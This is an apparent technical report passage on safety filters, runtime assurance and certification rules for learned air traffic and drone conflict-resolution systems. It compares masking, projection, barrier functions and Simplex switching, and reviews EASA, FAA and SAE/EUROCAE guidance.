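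The algorithm in *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) ranks solutions without a learned model. It searches for a feasible solution of each type in a fixed list, within a time limit, and picks the one that disturbs the flight least. If it finds none, it marks the conflict as unresolved. A safe manoeuvre may still exist, because the algorithm can find only solutions of the listed types, and only if its optimiser succeeds in time. A learned ranking could replace the ranking by disturbance without affecting the feasibility check.

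That check should also cover the rest of the traffic. In Mallard, Kent and colleagues include both the aircraft already under control and those due within the next 15 minutes. To keep this manageable, Mallard changes only the part of a plan that caused the conflict, for example by inserting a temporary sideways offset.

When each check takes this much computation, ranking the actions before checking them can make sense. Krasowski and colleagues describe a 2018 system in which the agent submits several actions in order of preference, and a "shield" carries out the highest-ranked safe one. If the model in the worked example ranked the left turns in the order 15, 5 and 10 degrees, the program would reject the 15-degree turn and approve the 5-degree turn without checking the 10-degree turn. If none of the actions passes, the shield picks a safe action at random.

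### Moving a proposal to the nearest permitted action

Projection accepts whatever the model proposes and changes it as little as possible. In symbols,

y* = argmin d(y, y′), over all y′ in F(x)

Here y is the proposed action, y′ is a candidate replacement, and F(x) is the feasible set in situation x. The function d measures the distance between two actions, such as the difference in heading, and "argmin" means the candidate with the smallest distance. If y is already permitted, its distance to itself is zero, so the layer returns y unchanged.

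Suppose the model proposes that A continue straight ahead, and the layer may choose any heading. Under the 5-mile rule and the area limit, A must turn left by at least 4.2 degrees or right by at least 15.1. The layer chooses the nearest permitted action, the 4.2-degree left turn, and A passes B at exactly 5.0 miles. Projection usually puts a corrected proposal right on the limit, so it needs an explicit margin even more than the other designs do. With the 7-mile threshold, the layer would choose an 8.1-degree left turn.

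If the model instead proposes the 10-degree right turn, the nearest permitted heading is 15.1 degrees to the right, which sends A across in front of B. A controller might much prefer to pass behind, and the model's other scores might reflect that preference. A mask would keep those scores, but projection discards them because it uses only the proposal and the distance from it.

For a drone that adjusts its path continuously, engineers often write the limit as a control barrier function. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the approach with cars in mind. It starts from a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, such as the distance to the other aircraft minus 5 miles. In the standard form that *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021)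 gives, a control action u is acceptable if

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The state x contains the positions and speeds, and f(x, u) is the rate at which x changes under the action u. The gradient ∇h(x) gives how much h changes with each part of the state, so the left side is the rate at which the safety margin grows, which is negative when the aircraft are getting closer. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. Engineers often use α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant.

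With γ = 0.5 per minute, two aircraft 9 miles apart have a margin of 4 miles and may close at no more than 2 miles a minute. At 6 miles apart they may close at half a mile a minute, and at 5 miles they may not close at all. If the condition holds throughout, the margin after t minutes is at least its starting value times exp(−γt), which never reaches zero.

The filter then solves a small projection problem at each moment:

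minimise ‖u − u_model‖² subject to the condition above

where u_model is the action the learned model proposed and the double bars measure the size of the change. If the controls affect the motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve quickly.

In the worked example, A and B start 59.5 miles apart and close at 11.3 miles a minute. With γ = 0.5, the filter would do nothing for nearly three minutes, until they were about 27.5 miles apart, and then bend A's path with small, continuous adjustments. With γ = 0.2, it would start at once. A drone's autopilot can follow such adjustments, but a controller can't radio a new heading every few seconds. Barrier functions are therefore better suited to automated drones than to advisories for airliners.

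A function qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state inside the safe region has at least one available action that meets the condition. If A could turn instantly, it could always stop the distance from shrinking by flying directly away from B, because the two are equally fast. If B were faster, no heading would meet the condition at some positions close to 5 miles apart, so "distance minus 5" would not qualify. Real aircraft take time to turn, so engineers need a more complicated function that accounts for this.

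Aircraft that start inside the safe region stay there if the function is valid, the model of their motion is accurate and correction is continuous. Krasowski and colleagues warn that valid functions are hard to find, especially around moving obstacles. Several limits can also conflict and leave the quadratic program without a solution, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*.

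Another kind of projection checks a short plan instead of a rate of change. The plan must obey the limits at every step and end in a region where a known controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. If the program finds no valid plan at the next step, the vehicle continues with the previous one. A robot might end its plan by standing still, but an airliner would need something like a holding pattern that no other traffic crosses. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee when moving obstacles change the safe region.

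### Switching to a verified controller

The Simplex architecture leaves the learned model in control until its behaviour is about to break a limit. *GURU* (2026) credits the pattern to a 2001 paper by Sha. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the architecture's parts. An unverified primary controller runs the system in normal operation, while a backup controller continuously calculates a safe response. A monitor checks for imminent violations, and a switch passes control to the backup when the monitor detects one.

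*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this arrangement because testing and verification before release can't guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations its designers expected. *GURU* extends it from one control loop to a hierarchy. Learned agents propose actions, a rules engine decides, and the verified part can be a solver or a detect-and-avoid algorithm.

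Suppose the backup in the worked example always turns A left by 10 degrees. The turn gives 8.0 miles of separation if A starts it now, and about a mile less for every minute of delay. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup within about three minutes to keep 5 miles, or one minute to keep 7. Until then, the learned model can try other solutions, and preferences can freely influence its choices. They have no influence after the switch, so an overly cautious monitor wastes most of what the model has learned.

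The traditional guarantee requires a correct monitor, a correct switch, and proof that the backup works from every state in which it might take over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* also describes a version that assumes nothing about the backup. The system calculates the backup's path during operation, checks it, and can return at any time to the most recent path that passed.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks of this kind can replace advance verification of the backup, though the checks still have to be right. This allows better backups, since many controllers that work well are difficult to verify in advance. In one case study, neural networks flying groups of simulated F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions.

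In the original design, the backup stays in control permanently after a switch. In air traffic control, one bad advisory would then end the learned system's help for the rest of the shift. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the neural network when doing so is safe and retrains the network on its unsafe proposals. Its test systems included a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. Retraining doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the monitor and backup stay the same.

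### Masking, projection and replacement compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared three of these approaches on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a small drone hovering in a vertical plane. In the main comparison, the "replacement" layer swapped an unsafe action for a random safe one, but they also tested a version that switched to a verified controller for that step. They trained five standard reinforcement learning algorithms with each layer, ten times each.

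None of the constraint layers allowed a violation in training or in the final tests. Without a layer, three of the five algorithms on the drone task ended with violation rates of 94% to 96%. A fourth, the version of PPO that chooses from a list of actions, had no violations in its 30 final test episodes. But it had broken limits during training, and 30 episodes are weak evidence about rare failures.

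The drone's performance varied with the layer used. The table gives the average reward in the final tests for four of the algorithms, and values closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN, list of actions | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

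Replacement did best on average, but projection did best with one algorithm and masking with another. Several of the differences were no larger than the variation between tests. Masking was at a disadvantage with continuous actions because the researchers' version could represent the safe actions only as a box centred on the middle of the full range. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless engineers already have a suitable formula, partly because small rounding errors could leave the method without a solution.

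The absence of violations is weak evidence about air traffic, because the researchers knew the drone's equations and the largest possible disturbance, and nothing else was flying. The experiment does confirm that the guarantee holds when its assumptions are met, regardless of the learning algorithm.

During training on the drone task, subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the layer changed an action improved the average reward for both replacement and projection. For PPO with a list of actions and projection, the share of steps in which the layer changed the action fell from 46% to 2%.

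The choice of which action to record in the training data also affected how often the layer intervened. With replacement and the same version of PPO, the layer intervened in 2% of steps when the model learned from its own proposals, and in 82% when the model learned from the corrected actions as if it had chosen them. PPO is designed for training data that come from the current model, and the corrected actions do not. A team that fine-tunes on operational records should therefore store both the model's proposals and the actions the layer issued.

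## When does a constraint layer fail?

A constraint layer can pass only an action that meets every rule, and sometimes no such action exists. This is most likely when several aircraft are close together, because a turn that solves one conflict can create another.

### A third aircraft

In the earlier crossing encounter, aircraft A was flying north and would have passed 2.8 nautical miles from aircraft B, which was flying east. Two left turns met both the 5-mile rule and the area limit. Now suppose aircraft C is flying south at the same level and speed, 60 miles north of A and 6 miles west of A's track.

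| Advisory for A | Closest approach to B | Closest approach to C | Outside the restricted area? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2.8 miles | 6.0 miles | Yes |
| Turn right 10 degrees | 2.4 miles | 11.2 miles | Yes |
| Turn left 5 degrees | 5.4 miles | 3.4 miles | Yes |
| Turn left 10 degrees | 8.0 miles | 0.7 miles | Yes |
| Turn left 15 degrees | 10.6 miles | 1.9 miles | No |

A could avoid B by turning left 5 or 10 degrees, and C by continuing or turning right. No advisory on the list avoids both, so the feasible set is empty.

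The list is short and covers only one aircraft, so it misses manoeuvres that would work here. A 20-degree right turn would take A 7.5 miles in front of B and well clear of C. Turning B left by 10 degrees while A continues would keep all three at least 6 miles apart, provided B's new path avoids the restricted area. A layer should search more widely before reporting that no safe option exists, though each extra option takes time to check and more traffic could block those options too.

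Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues (2019), in *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications*, give an example in which a wider search would not help. Three small fixed-wing drones are flying at their lowest speed. The safety conditions for drones 1 and 2, and for drones 1 and 3, are

ω₁ + ω₂ ≤ −2 and ω₁ + ω₃ ≥ 2

where ω is a drone's turn rate, from −1 (hardest right) to 1 (hardest left). The first condition makes drone 1 turn as hard right as it can, and the second makes it turn as hard left as it can. Each condition is valid for its own pair, but drone 1 can't meet both.

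Squires and colleagues remedy this by building every pair's condition around the same escape manoeuvre, such as everyone turning left. At any position that is safe under all the conditions, that manoeuvre then satisfies them all. In their simulation, 20 drones on collision courses kept a safe distance. However, the filter is more cautious than necessary, because it treats a position as unsafe if the shared manoeuvre would fail there, even if a different one would work. Every drone also needs the positions of all the others.

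Conflicts of this kind are uncommon in en-route control. SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving*, a guide to controllers' methods, describes conflicts among three or more aircraft as rare and treats most of them as several two-aircraft conflicts at once. Such conflicts are more likely in dense drone traffic. Twenty drones form 190 pairs to keep apart, but if each drone can accelerate in three directions, there are only 60 accelerations to adjust. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) finds that incompatible constraints become more likely as the number of drones grows.

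Right-of-way rules have the same weakness. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) notes that rules designed for two aircraft give no guarantee once others are nearby. In a simulation in *Comparing the Performance of Traffic Coordination Methods for Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2021), one aircraft turned to avoid a second while the second was avoiding a third, and the manoeuvres then drew in a fourth.

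### Acting before the options run out

If no turn works, a level change may work. SKYbrary describes a change of 1,000 feet for a few minutes as a typical solution when two level aircraft cross. If the lower level is free, A could descend 1,000 feet, let B cross above and then climb back.

If A continues, it will come within 5 miles of B in 4.9 minutes. If the pilot takes up to a minute to respond and A then descends at 1,000 feet per minute, the instruction must go out within 2.9 minutes, or the fallback may fail too. Waiting for C to pass and then turning left is riskier. With a 20-degree turn at that moment, A would pass 5.7 miles from B, but only 3.8 miles if the pilot started the turn a minute late.

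DAIDALUS, NASA's detect-and-avoid program, can calculate the last time at which a turn, speed change or climb would still keep an aircraft well clear of another. Each calculation covers only one other aircraft, so it may show time remaining for a turn that a third aircraft already blocks.

When no manoeuvre can keep the aircraft well clear, DAIDALUS looks for one that preserves a smaller protected volume. If none exists, it shrinks the volume again, and it stops offering recovery manoeuvres when the aircraft cannot avoid even the near mid-air collision volume. This is a sensible way to limit the danger, but the aircraft are no longer complying with the original rule.

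Recovery also depends more on accurate data. Hagen et al. (2013) tested recovery algorithms whose proofs assumed perfect data, instant manoeuvres and identical information on every aircraft. These assumptions were adequate when aircraft were far from losing separation, but not after they had lost it.

Level changes pose a further problem when drones choose their own escape manoeuvres. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* points out that if both aircraft climb, neither avoids the other. Its simulation used a fixed priority order to decide which aircraft would manoeuvre, and that aircraft could only climb. Controllers avoid this problem because they instruct the aircraft.

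A layer can also reduce the risk that no action satisfies every constraint. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) suggests enforcing the constraints earlier, flying more slowly, or making more acceleration available. Enforcing them earlier means more interventions in encounters that would have resolved themselves. Flying more slowly makes flights longer, and airliners can't slow down much.

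The onboard collision avoidance system acts too late to replace an early fallback. It warns roughly 20 to 35 seconds before a predicted collision, according to *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*. The paper discusses a separate ground system that would take over automatically before then, when the predicted time to a loss of separation fell below a threshold.

### The leaky corner

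Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, use reachability analysis to find out when it is too late for two aircraft to avoid each other. For each starting state s, which includes positions, headings and speeds, they calculate

V(s) = the largest closest approach that the two aircraft can achieve if both do their best to avoid each other

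If V(s) is below the required distance, no sequence of actions can prevent a violation. Otherwise, a safety filter can keep the two aircraft apart by adjusting their actions.

With three aircraft, every pair can pass this test even when the three can no longer all stay safely apart. Choi and colleagues simulate an air taxi flying at 110 knots towards two others, which are about 1.3 kilometres ahead and approaching on either side of its path. When only one of the others is present, it and the air taxi avoid each other. When all three are present, they try to keep apart but still violate the safety distance. This happens in what researchers call a "leaky corner", a region inside the safe set for each pair but outside the safe set for the whole group.

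Calculating V for all three air taxis together would be the obvious remedy, but it would take far longer. Describing a pair takes five numbers (two for relative position, one for relative heading and two for speeds), and the calculation for a pair took under an hour on one graphics card. Describing three air taxis takes nine numbers. With 50 grid values for each number, the grid would have about six million times as many points, so a one-hour calculation would take roughly 700 years if the time grew in proportion.

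Choi and colleagues instead calculate a larger region that is easier to avoid. They find the "conflict range", the distance beyond which an aircraft can stay safe from another no matter what the other does. For air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart, it is 4,600 feet. If only one other aircraft is inside the range, the two can cooperate, and the rest can keep away regardless of what the pair does. The proof holds only from one aircraft's viewpoint, since its neighbours may also get in each other's way.

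### Three layers and their results

Their system uses this result in three layers:

1. A learned policy chooses each aircraft's action. Training penalises it when more than one other aircraft is inside the conflict range and getting closer.
2. A prioritisation step picks the neighbour that poses the most urgent risk.
3. A safety filter makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the aircraft safe from that neighbour.

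The filter avoids contradictory constraints by enforcing only one at a time, for a single pair of aircraft. Keeping the aircraft clear of its other neighbours then depends largely on the learned policy having avoided crowded airspace.

In a hardware test, three small drones had to fly through two shared waypoints before landing at separate places. They took 12.95 seconds with the full method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter but flown with it. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from the others at its first waypoint, so that drone missed the waypoint and had to go round again. A motion-capture system supplied accurate positions, so the test did not cover sensor errors.

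The method also worked well with more drones than it was trained with. Choi and colleagues trained it with four drones, tested it in simulation with eight, and recorded no near-collisions. With two other methods, near-collisions made up about 9% of the recorded data.

Air taxis were harder to keep apart because they can't stop and they turn slowly. Choi and colleagues simulated peak traffic around San Francisco Bay with a required distance of 1,500 feet between aircraft, and ran each policy 25 times per scenario. In the table, "near-collision" means any distance below 1,500 feet. The last column shows how often several aircraft were within the conflict range.

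| Scenario and training | Mean travel time | Near-collision share | Several aircraft in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, without filter | 676 seconds | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging, with filter | 618 seconds | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging, with filter and penalty | 451 seconds | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing, without filter | 987 seconds | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing, with filter | 781 seconds | 0.129% | 3.8% |
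| Crossing, with filter and penalty | 661 seconds | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both scenarios. It reduced the near-collision share by about 60% in the merging scenario but hardly changed it in the crossing scenario. Training with the filter alone more than doubled the share there, so the penalty evidently matters.

Near-collisions never fell to zero. If each sample in the data represents one aircraft for one second, then in the best crossing result, aircraft still spent a combined total of about six seconds per run closer than the required distance. Choi and colleagues describe the simulations as an emergency in which central traffic control has failed, and they expect a working traffic management system to be much safer. They also acknowledge that their guarantees cover only pairs of aircraft and horizontal movement.

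### Wrong positions, winds and late turns

The 2-mile margin in the earlier example has to cover several errors at once. If a tailwind makes A fly 10 knots faster than predicted, its 10-degree left turn leaves it 7.5 miles from B instead of 8.0. If the pilot also starts the turn a minute late, the distance falls to 6.5 miles. That is still lawful, but a larger wind error, a slower response or an inaccurate radar position could use up the rest of the margin.

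A constraint layer that checks each instruction separately could also approve two that an aircraft can't carry out together. SKYbrary's example of incompatible instructions is a fast descent for an aircraft that is already slowing down.

In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) made an early attempt to protect a learned model from uncertainty by voting. They made five copies of the traffic data with small random errors and ran the network several times on each copy, switching off a random fifth of certain units each time. They then chose the speed instruction by vote. In heavy traffic on one unfamiliar route layout, the average number of aircraft that left the sector without coming within 3 miles of another rose from 18.8 to 29.2, apparently out of 30. On another layout, it rose only from 20.9 to 24.4.

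The vote made the model more robust but did not enforce the 3-mile rule, so the module would issue an unsafe instruction if most runs agreed on it. The reported tests also varied routes and traffic density, so they are better evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar traffic than of how it handles wrong aircraft positions.

Position errors are a serious problem for small drones in cities. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) cites GPS errors of 10 to 60 metres among tall buildings. Drones learn each other's positions from broadcasts, and each broadcast relies on the sender's GPS, so interference can corrupt the position data for all the traffic. A constraint layer that uses the same broadcasts will have the same position errors as the model.

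Zongo and colleagues trained a policy against observation errors chosen to do the most harm. In simulation, collision rates stayed near zero with up to a 35% chance of a corrupted observation. This training reduces the risk but provides no hard limit, and errors outside the range used in training could still cause trouble.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested two ways to protect a policy trained only on accurate positions. The simulations had about 65 delivery drones, which could speed up, slow down or hold speed. A simulated adversary chose position errors of up to 60 metres in each direction, aiming to hide danger. Both methods first calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions.

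The first method filtered actions. A speed choice passed if it would not shrink a safety margin, based on distance and closing speed, by more than 20% in the next second. If the policy's choice failed, the filter substituted the nearest one that passed, or the least bad one if none did. The second method gave the policy the dangerous version of the traffic and used whatever action it chose.

Filtering the actions did not measurably change the number of near mid-air collisions, which this study defined as passing within 100 metres. Correcting the observations reduced the average from 0.24 to 0.02 per run. Zongo and Wei explain that the filter checked only one second ahead, whereas the policy had learned to resolve encounters over many steps. One speed change moves a drone by less than 3 metres in the first second, so a one-second check can barely distinguish a good choice from a bad one.

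The result is a strong argument against short-sighted filters, but a filter that predicts whole paths several minutes ahead, as Mallard does, might perform quite differently. Zongo and Wei also note that action filtering can offer a formal guarantee that does not depend on the policy, while correcting observations offers none. Their results show how much such a guarantee depends on its assumptions. At least one action passed the check in nearly every decision, yet near mid-air collisions were about as common as without the filter. One likely reason is that each drone's check was calculated as if the others would hold their speed.

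Correcting positions also has limits. Zongo and Wei assumed that headings were accurate, and they note that false headings could make a head-on encounter look like a crossing one. For a hard rule, it would make sense to give the corrected traffic data to both the policy and a separate check with a longer look-ahead.

### When the margin is too large

Besides removing lawful turns, the 7-mile threshold can cause unnecessary manoeuvres. If B were not there, A and C would pass 6 miles apart, which meets the 5-mile rule, but the layer would still make one of them turn. In busy airspace, each unnecessary manoeuvre can bring an aircraft closer to another.

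When Zongo and Wei set their action filter to assume the largest possible errors, it overrode nearly every decision when the actual errors were small, without making the drones safer. Even their better method may have done some harm when positions were accurate. Near mid-air collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per run. Chance could explain a difference that small, but unnecessary slowing in dense traffic is also a plausible cause.

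The usual remedy is to match the margin to measured errors. Zongo and Wei suggest assuming larger errors among tall buildings than in suburbs. This requires good local data, and too small a margin gives little protection. When set for only 10% of the maximum error, their second method lost most of its benefit once actual errors exceeded about 25%. In en-route control, the margin could shrink as aircraft get closer and predictions improve, but waiting for a better prediction leaves less time to act.

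### A model that keeps proposing blocked actions

Even an accurate layer works poorly with a model that doesn't account for it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier findings that such a model may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. The layer then determines much of the behaviour, and the operator gets the layer's substitutes instead of the advisories that preference training was meant to produce. This can waste a lot of time, as it did for the drone that had to go round again.

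The main remedy is to train the model with the constraint layer in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and operation, so the model is trained on the results of each override and learns to avoid unnecessary ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that filtering need not lower the best performance a model can reach, though it doesn't show that a particular training run will reach that performance.

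In Choi and colleagues' simulations, six drones each had three waypoints to reach, and the filter was active in every test. Drones trained without the filter reached 2.11 waypoints on average, compared with 2.33 for those trained with it. Adding the penalty for crowding raised the average to 2.42. Across these three setups, the share of encounters with several drones inside the conflict range fell from 21.9% to 16.9% and then 15.1%.

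Results also depend on how engineers introduce the filter during training. Choi and colleagues left the filter off for the first half of training and then raised the required distance gradually, so that the policy could explore before the restrictions tightened. With the filter at full strength from the start, the drones reached 2.20 waypoints. Penalising the policy whenever the filter changed its action reduced crowded encounters to 6.9%, but the drones reached only 1.74 waypoints. A similar penalty had improved average reward in Krasowski and colleagues' single-drone experiment, so engineers need to test such penalties in traffic.

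A model trained with a safety filter may also perform badly without it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) acknowledges this but says it is not a problem if the filter stays on in operation. An air traffic system would still need a plan for when the filter fails. If the rules change, the model may need retraining to avoid actions that the new filter blocks.

### A missing rule

A constraint layer, like the weighted formulas, can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote down. If the system breaks such a rule, its own records will still show full compliance.

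The level change that resolved A's conflict could cause this kind of failure. Aircraft flying in opposite directions normally use alternating levels, so a 1,000-foot descent puts A at a level meant for oncoming traffic. According to SKYbrary, an aircraft in a crossing conflict can use such a level for a short time before returning to its cruising level. A layer that checked only distances might leave A at the lower level, and this could go unnoticed until another flight approached head-on.

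A constraint layer can fail because it is missing a hazard, as well as because it is missing a rule. *GURU* describes a demonstration in which aircraft had to avoid falling debris. DAIDALUS checked only the objects that the surrounding software supplied, so it would have missed any fragment that software left out. Even with the fragments included, reacting to their current positions led to some violations in the example shown. *GURU* reports that a manoeuvre based on a forecast avoided those violations.

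Software errors can have the same effect. According to NASA's documentation, DAIDALUS methods "fail silently" when they receive invalid data, returning an invalid value instead of stopping the program. For example, the alert level for an unrecognised aircraft is negative, and a program that reacts only to levels above zero would treat that as "no alert". Counting any invalid result as a failed check would prevent this, but it would also block some lawful advisories whenever data drop out.

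Finding a missing rule requires information from outside the layer. A second team could write its own checker from the regulations, run recorded advisories through both programs, and investigate every disagreement. Controllers' reasons for rejecting advisories that the layer had approved would also help. Both methods take skilled staff time and have to continue as airspace and procedures change, and they would still miss a rule that both teams and the controllers had overlooked.

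## What do regulators accept as evidence of compliance?

Nobody can prove that a set of written rules is complete, so a regulator has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for a system to enter service. As of late 2026, neither Europe nor the United States has final, detailed rules for making that decision about learned air traffic systems. The draft rules suit models that learned from fixed data and no longer change. They leave reinforcement learning for later, including much of preference-based fine-tuning.

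For conventional software, aviation regulators look mainly at how engineers built it and rarely ask for a measured failure rate. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the usual evidence, which shows that engineers wrote down what the software must do, traced every function to one of those requirements, and tested each one, including with failed equipment and invalid inputs. Engineers can't trace a neural network this way because its weights come from training, and nobody can identify the ones that carry out the 5-mile rule. High accuracy on test data doesn't make up for the missing tracing, since the model can still fail in conditions that the data left out.

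### Europe's levels and draft rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much they do without a person. EASA (2026) set out four levels for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, lists their subdivisions. The examples in the table are illustrative.

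| Level | What the person does | Possible air traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no direct contact with the system | Software that sorts radar data in the background |
| 1A | Makes every decision, with a better picture of the situation | A display that highlights a likely conflict |
| 1B | Makes every decision, with suggestions | An advisory to turn right 10 degrees |
| 2A and 2B | Oversees a system that acts, and can override it | A digital controller that handles some of the flights |
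| 3A | Steps in from a distance when alerted | A drone separation service with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Nothing | The same service without the supervisor |

Most of the advisories discussed so far belong to Level 1B. The level depends on how an operator uses the model, so the same model moves to Level 2 or 3 if its turn instructions go straight to the aircraft. In Sharifi and colleagues' experiment, each drone carried out the model's speed changes without anyone checking them, which would be Level 3 in real airspace.

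The legal reason for new rules is the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in phases. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's main duties on high-risk systems, but those duties reach aviation only indirectly. Article 108 requires the EU to take them into account when it writes aviation rules, including those for air traffic services and drones. For developers of conflict advisories, the date that matters most is therefore when these aviation rules, which are still drafts, take effect.

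EASA published the first draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It expects the material to maintain the current level of safety. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the draft covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA intends to extend it later to reinforcement learning and generative AI. It also planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general requirements to the rules for each aviation domain. Comments on the first draft closed in March. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

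Only some of the systems in earlier experiments fall within these limits. Guleria's imitation models learned from recorded solutions, so they fit the draft. The GRPO version of the drone model does not, even though its labels came from the same program as the supervised version's. It is unclear whether direct preference optimisation fits. Like supervised learning, it uses a fixed set of labelled records, but each record shows only which of two advisories someone preferred, and neither has to be correct.

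### What EASA's newest guidance adds

EASA has been developing its ideas in a series of non-binding concept papers. The previous paper, issued in 2024, includes two detailed air traffic examples, on predicting flight paths and on spacing arrivals. Neither involves proposing how to resolve a conflict, although EASA slides published by ICAO list conflict detection and resolution among the uses of AI in air traffic management.

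In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for ten weeks of comment. It adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. The 2024 paper noted that aviation's safety standards were leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based methods. A constraint layer appeals to developers for much the same reason.

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. According to mefby, the developer shows that the training data, scenarios or knowledge are correct, complete and representative, and that the model can handle situations it has not encountered. For reinforcement learning, the scenarios matter as much as the data because the model learns from the situations the simulator generates.

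The reward would need similar scrutiny, since an error in it affects everything the model learns. If engineers wrote the reward, they could search for ways to score well while breaking a rule. In the drone experiment, this search would have shown that the reward gave "Accelerate" a higher score than "Hold" when the right answer was "Decelerate". If the reward came from controllers' comparisons, the developer would have to show who made them, what was on their displays at the time, and which kinds of encounter they never saw.

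EASA accepts that nobody can test every behaviour of a learned system, so it has the developer declare an operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions the system can handle, and keep the system inside it. For air traffic, the domain might specify the number of aircraft in the sector, the quality of the radar data and the range of winds. A monitor can then hand control back if, for example, a twelfth aircraft enters the sector and the developer tested the system with only eleven.

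This is useful, but a system can stay inside the domain and still not comply. Choi and colleagues' leaky corner needs only three air taxis, so it can occur in any domain that allows three. The monitor therefore has to check the advisory as well as the conditions.

For Level 3, EASA also proposes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring in place of a human. A constraint layer could be part of such a system, provided it doesn't depend on the same position data as the model it monitors.

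EASA's position is that a software tool an aviation organisation uses in its own work may not need formal qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification that matches the risk. EASA does not extend this position to operational advisories, but the principle supports the same design, because there is less to prove about a learned model when safety depends less on it.

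### The draft industry standard

Regulators usually write general requirements and accept an industry standard as one way to meet them. SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, a European one, are writing such a standard for machine learning, ARP6983 / ED-324. Their presentation to an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a first issue that covers only models that are trained by supervised learning and stop learning before they enter service.

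The standard also does not cover the most critical functions. Aviation grades airborne software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The standard applies only up to level C and the corresponding grades for ground systems. Engineers must still assess the hazards of the whole system, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment calls for a higher grade.

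The grade a conflict adviser would need depends on the system around it. If its turns went straight to aircraft, a failure could contribute to a collision, and the required grade might well be too high for a learned model to meet. If a conventional program checks each turn first, engineers can argue that the program performs the critical function and ask for a lower grade for the model. The program then needs the higher grade, and aviation has established methods for meeting it.

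In August 2025 the two bodies were working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning is due on 30 June 2027. That report should only identify the gaps, so developers who use reinforcement learning will probably wait longer for a standard that covers their systems.

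SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either qualified or not, so a company that retrained its model every week on its controllers' latest feedback would have to assess a new version every week. Krasowski pointed out that keeping the constraint layer unchanged would save some of that work. The company would still need to repeat its tests of how the model and the layer work together.

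### The American position

In its July 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in use, from learning AI, which changes while it operates. It proposes to start with lower-risk uses and to work within existing aviation processes where it can. The roadmap is a plan and does not define a compliance test for preference-trained advisers.

Research on the roadmap's harder cases is still incomplete. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, reviews current verification and validation methods. It describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify AI with confidence, and collision avoidance is one of its examples.

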